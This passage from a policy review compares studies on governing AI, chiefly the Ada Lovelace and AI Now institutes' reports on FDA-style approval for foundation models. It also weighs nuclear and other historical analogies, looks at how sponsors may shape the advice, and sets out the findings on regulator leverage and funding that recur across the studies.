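The Ada Lovelace Institute based its paper on published literature and interviews with 20 experts from industry, universities, think tanks and government. It focused on Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category, and asked whether similar oversight could work for foundation models, the general-purpose AI models, such as GPT-4, that other companies build products on. The institute judged these models to be at least as complex as Class III devices, more novel, and potentially just as dangerous.

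The institute made 16 recommendations. The central one would require developers to get a regulator's approval before selling a foundation model, by providing enough evidence that it is safe. Some high-risk applications would need separate approval. The institute also wants developers to notify regulators of large training runs and report near misses, and regulators to be able to force a harmful model out of use. It did not try to establish whether the FDA's approach is the best one for AI.

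The AI Now Institute brought together former officials, academics, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to ask whether AI needs an FDA. Many answered "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute examines what the FDA does to drug companies at each stage and asks which of those powers would help with AI, but takes no position on creating a new agency. It wants AI developers to document their models and training data, and to show evidence of benefits as well as an absence of harm. It also wants penalties that the largest companies cannot treat as a normal business expense.

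One of its more original points is that the buyer of an AI system is often not the person it affects. An employer may buy software to screen job applicants, who may never learn that it exists. Giving the employer better information would do little to help an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects.

It is hard to tell how far the experts agreed with the recommendations. The methods section describes an earlier memo as representing their "rough consensus", but the conclusion says that the group neither sought nor reached consensus. The recommendations are best read as the institute's interpretation of an expert discussion.

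### Where the FDA studies agree

Both institutes agree with Benamouzig and Carpenter, who wrote Microsoft's chapter on drugs, that the FDA depends on its power to block sales, which also makes companies produce evidence. The AI Now Institute takes this argument partly from the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who writes that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the developer. Without that requirement, the public has to show that a product has already done harm.

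They also agree that a regulator should ask whether a product works. Before a drug trial, the FDA and the company agree on an end point, the result that will count as success, such as lower blood pressure. A company selling software that detects a disease could likewise agree in advance on how many cases the software must catch. Makers of general chatbots seldom promise anything so specific, which is one reason the FDA's method is harder to use on general models.

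All three studies support checks after approval, and the AI Now Institute explains best why those checks tend to be weaker than the ones before it. A drug company needs the FDA's permission before it can earn anything from a drug, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. Once the drug is on sale, the agency has to find the harm and act against a product that people already use. Doctors and insurers provide some protection, because they can decline to prescribe or pay for a drug that the FDA has approved. AI has few equivalents to these doctors and insurers. Cloud providers could refuse to run a model, but the largest ones sell AI themselves.

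### Where the two institutes part

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the foundation model itself to require approval because a flaw there can spread to every product built on it. The AI Now Institute had already questioned this in an interim memo (2024), and did so again in its full report in August. In the memo, AI Now argued that the FDA's approach works best for a particular application, since nobody can list in advance everything that could go wrong with a general model. It suggested looking instead to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

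The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that the FDA's methods may miss systemic risks and unexpected abilities in AI, because medical devices have narrow uses. The two positions are easier to reconcile if approval has a limited purpose. A regulator can test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon without knowing the model's other uses, but it cannot certify the model as safe and effective for every use.

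The institutes also disagree about industry fees. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends mandatory fees to keep regulators and outside evaluators independent, and says that such fees supply about half of the FDA's budget. The AI Now Institute sees them as a threat to the FDA's independence and cites an estimate that they fund 65 per cent of the agency's work. The higher figure probably refers to the FDA's human drugs program, which depends more on fees than the rest of the agency.

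AI Now mainly objects to how the FDA gets the money. The agency negotiates a five-year fee agreement with the companies and then reports to them on how it spent the fees and whether it met its deadlines. A legislature could set a compulsory charge without giving companies that influence. This would give both institutes most of what they want.

The Ada Lovelace Institute overstates the record of outside evaluators when it says that, across industries, third-party evaluation has "consistently proven higher quality" than companies' evaluations of themselves or their partners. The rating agencies that misled investors before 2008 were also third parties, paid by the companies they rated. The institute's proposal that regulators hire the evaluators would avoid that problem, and the evidence supports this arrangement better than it supports third-party evaluation in general.

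Interviews and expert meetings can help explain how a regulator gets companies to cooperate, and the studies are most convincing on that subject. These methods cannot show how many lives drug approval has saved, or how many patients died while waiting for a useful drug.

### Cases, years and measures

The programs may have reached different conclusions because they chose different cases, covered different years, measured different outcomes or had sponsors with different goals.

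The choice of case often determines what kind of lesson an author can draw from it. Zaidi and Dafoe give five reasons for studying nuclear technology, including that policymakers took it seriously from the start, that many people considered it an existential threat, and that its effects were highly uncertain. Most of these reasons concern how people reacted to the bomb, so Zaidi and Dafoe draw lessons about secrecy, public opinion and experts. Vermeer compares technologies by features such as barriers to entry and physical assets, and concludes that officials should look for physical assets to control.

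Even within the FDA, the lesson depends on which products a study examines. The Ada Lovelace Institute studied the agency's strictest review, which applies to Class III devices, but by its own account only about 2 per cent of the software that the FDA treats as a medical device is in that class. Most medical software goes through a lighter review, and CSET and CNAS looked at that route and its problem of predicate creep. An official who read only one of these studies would get a misleading idea of how the FDA handles software.

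The years a study covers explain much of the disagreement about nuclear weapons, as the count of new nuclear states shows. The year it was written can matter too, because AI itself has changed. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe wrote that AI differed from nuclear technology in having lower barriers to entry. In 2024, Vermeer listed an extremely high threshold of technology and expertise as something the two had in common. Zaidi and Dafoe were writing about AI in general, while Vermeer had in mind the large generative models that had appeared since.

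One test of these explanations is whether two authors would still disagree if they had used the same boundary, years and measure. On nuclear weapons they probably would not, since Allen and Chan would accept that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Vermeer would accept that accidents happened. The dispute over biotechnology would mostly disappear as well. The disagreement about approving foundation models would remain, because the two institutes describe the FDA in much the same way but differ about AI, so more research on the history of drug regulation would do little to settle it.

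### Sponsors' aims and their advice

The influence of sponsors is harder to test. The table sets what each one said it wanted beside what its authors recommended.

| Sponsor | Stated aim | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| IARPA's director | Advice for the whole US government on AI and national security | Keep the American lead, fund research, create safety organisations |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Help people discussing powerful technologies consider more possibilities | Take radical cooperation seriously, expect secrecy and muddle |
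| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Advance the security of the United States, its allies and the world | Match governance to the kind of AI, avoid setting security against the economy |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Inform policymakers' decisions about foundation models | Require approval, outside audits and a well-funded regulator |
| AI Now Institute | Identify the powers needed to govern AI effectively | Require documentation and proof of benefit, control entry to the market |
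| Microsoft | Learn how other fields test products and judge risks | Weigh trade-offs, fit tests to uses, avoid rules that are hard to undo |

In every row, the advice suits the sponsor. A suspicious reader would say that Microsoft found reasons for flexible rules because they are cheaper for Microsoft. That reader could also point out that IARPA's director received a recommendation for more IARPA funding, and that a RAND center devoted to American security treated economic strength as part of security. The innocent explanation is that sponsors ask about what they work on. A study for an intelligence official will naturally contain advice for intelligence agencies, and the encryption controls did hurt American companies.

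It is just as reasonable to be suspicious of the two institutes that wanted stronger regulation. An April 2026 news report, which the AI Now Institute includes in its list of press coverage, describes the institute as having advocated AI regulation. AI Now chose the FDA as its case study because people cite that agency most often when they call for a stronger regime, so it was always likely to find powers worth copying. The Ada Lovelace Institute published its paper while European governments were finishing the AI Act, and suggested that the EU could learn most about approving foundation models and monitoring them after release. The timing could be a sign of lobbying, but it is also when such research would be most useful to lawmakers.

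Explanations based on motives can also be too flexible. The AI Now Institute reports that Microsoft lobbied for a licensing scheme for AI, and asks whether such a scheme would bring more scrutiny or favour the companies that already lead the industry. If self-interest explains both Microsoft's support for licences and its warnings about rigid rules, it can't predict what the company will recommend.

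Comparing sponsors gives better evidence of their influence. The two institutes both favoured stronger regulation but disagreed about approving foundation models and about industry fees, so their shared goal did not determine the details. Both agreed with Microsoft's experts about the FDA's veto, although Microsoft had very different interests. The clearest sign of a sponsor's influence is Microsoft's summary, which left out its expert's point about the veto. Sponsors seem to have more influence over the question and the summary than over what a named specialist writes about the history.

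Readers can also compare a sponsor's publications with its lobbying. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, did this with an OpenAI policy paper in April 2026. She told the Guardian that the paper sounded favourable to oversight, but that the company had lobbied very successfully for an aggressively deregulatory administration.

### Findings that recur

The most widely shared finding is that a regulator needs to control something that companies or governments cannot do without. For nuclear technology this was mainly enriched uranium and plutonium, for drugs it is permission to sell, and for airlines it is access to foreign airports. Encryption also fits the pattern, since American officials had no comparable control over software that anyone could copy. The agreement is fairly strong evidence because the conclusions come from separate histories and sponsors with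 opposed interests published them. But researchers tend to study regulators known for their power, so they may have overlooked gentler arrangements that worked.

Several programs also conclude that regulators need money and expert staff. The AI Now Institute compares the FDA's 2024 budget of $7.2 billion with the 2023 budget of $430 million at the Federal Trade Commission, which has done much of the AI enforcement in the United States. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that Britain's civil aviation regulator employs more than 1,000 people and its nuclear regulator about 700. Allen and Chan reached a similar conclusion about military safety organisations. The finding is plausible, but many of the experts these programs consulted had worked for regulators or spent their careers studying them, and people with that background tend to favour generous funding for regulators.

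The programs agree less about whether rules need consensus. Vermeer considers shared norms critical, and the open call's study of bank capital rules reached a similar conclusion. Drug regulation suggests otherwise. The AI Now Institute's account of the FDA is largely a series of scandals that led Congress to act, and it quotes the lawyer Andrew Tutt, who wrote that the agency had met "steep resistance at every stage". Consensus probably matters most where nobody can compel the participants, as when scientists pause their own work or governments negotiate a treaty. A national legislature can act without the industry's agreement, especially after a disaster.

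Some of the agreement between studies about how AI resembles nuclear weapons also comes from their shared use of one scholar, Matthijs Maas. Vermeer lists three similarities and two differences between AI and nuclear technology, and credits two of the similarities and both differences to a 2018 work by Maas. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a 2019 article by Maas on lessons from nuclear arms control.

The two institutes that wrote about the FDA are connected in a similar way. The AI Now Institute cites *Safe before sale*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had earlier cited a clip of Kapczynski that AI Now published. Kapczynski also sat on the advisory council for AI Now's project. Both institutes use a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, is among the people Zaidi and Dafoe thank most warmly for help with their history of the Baruch Plan.
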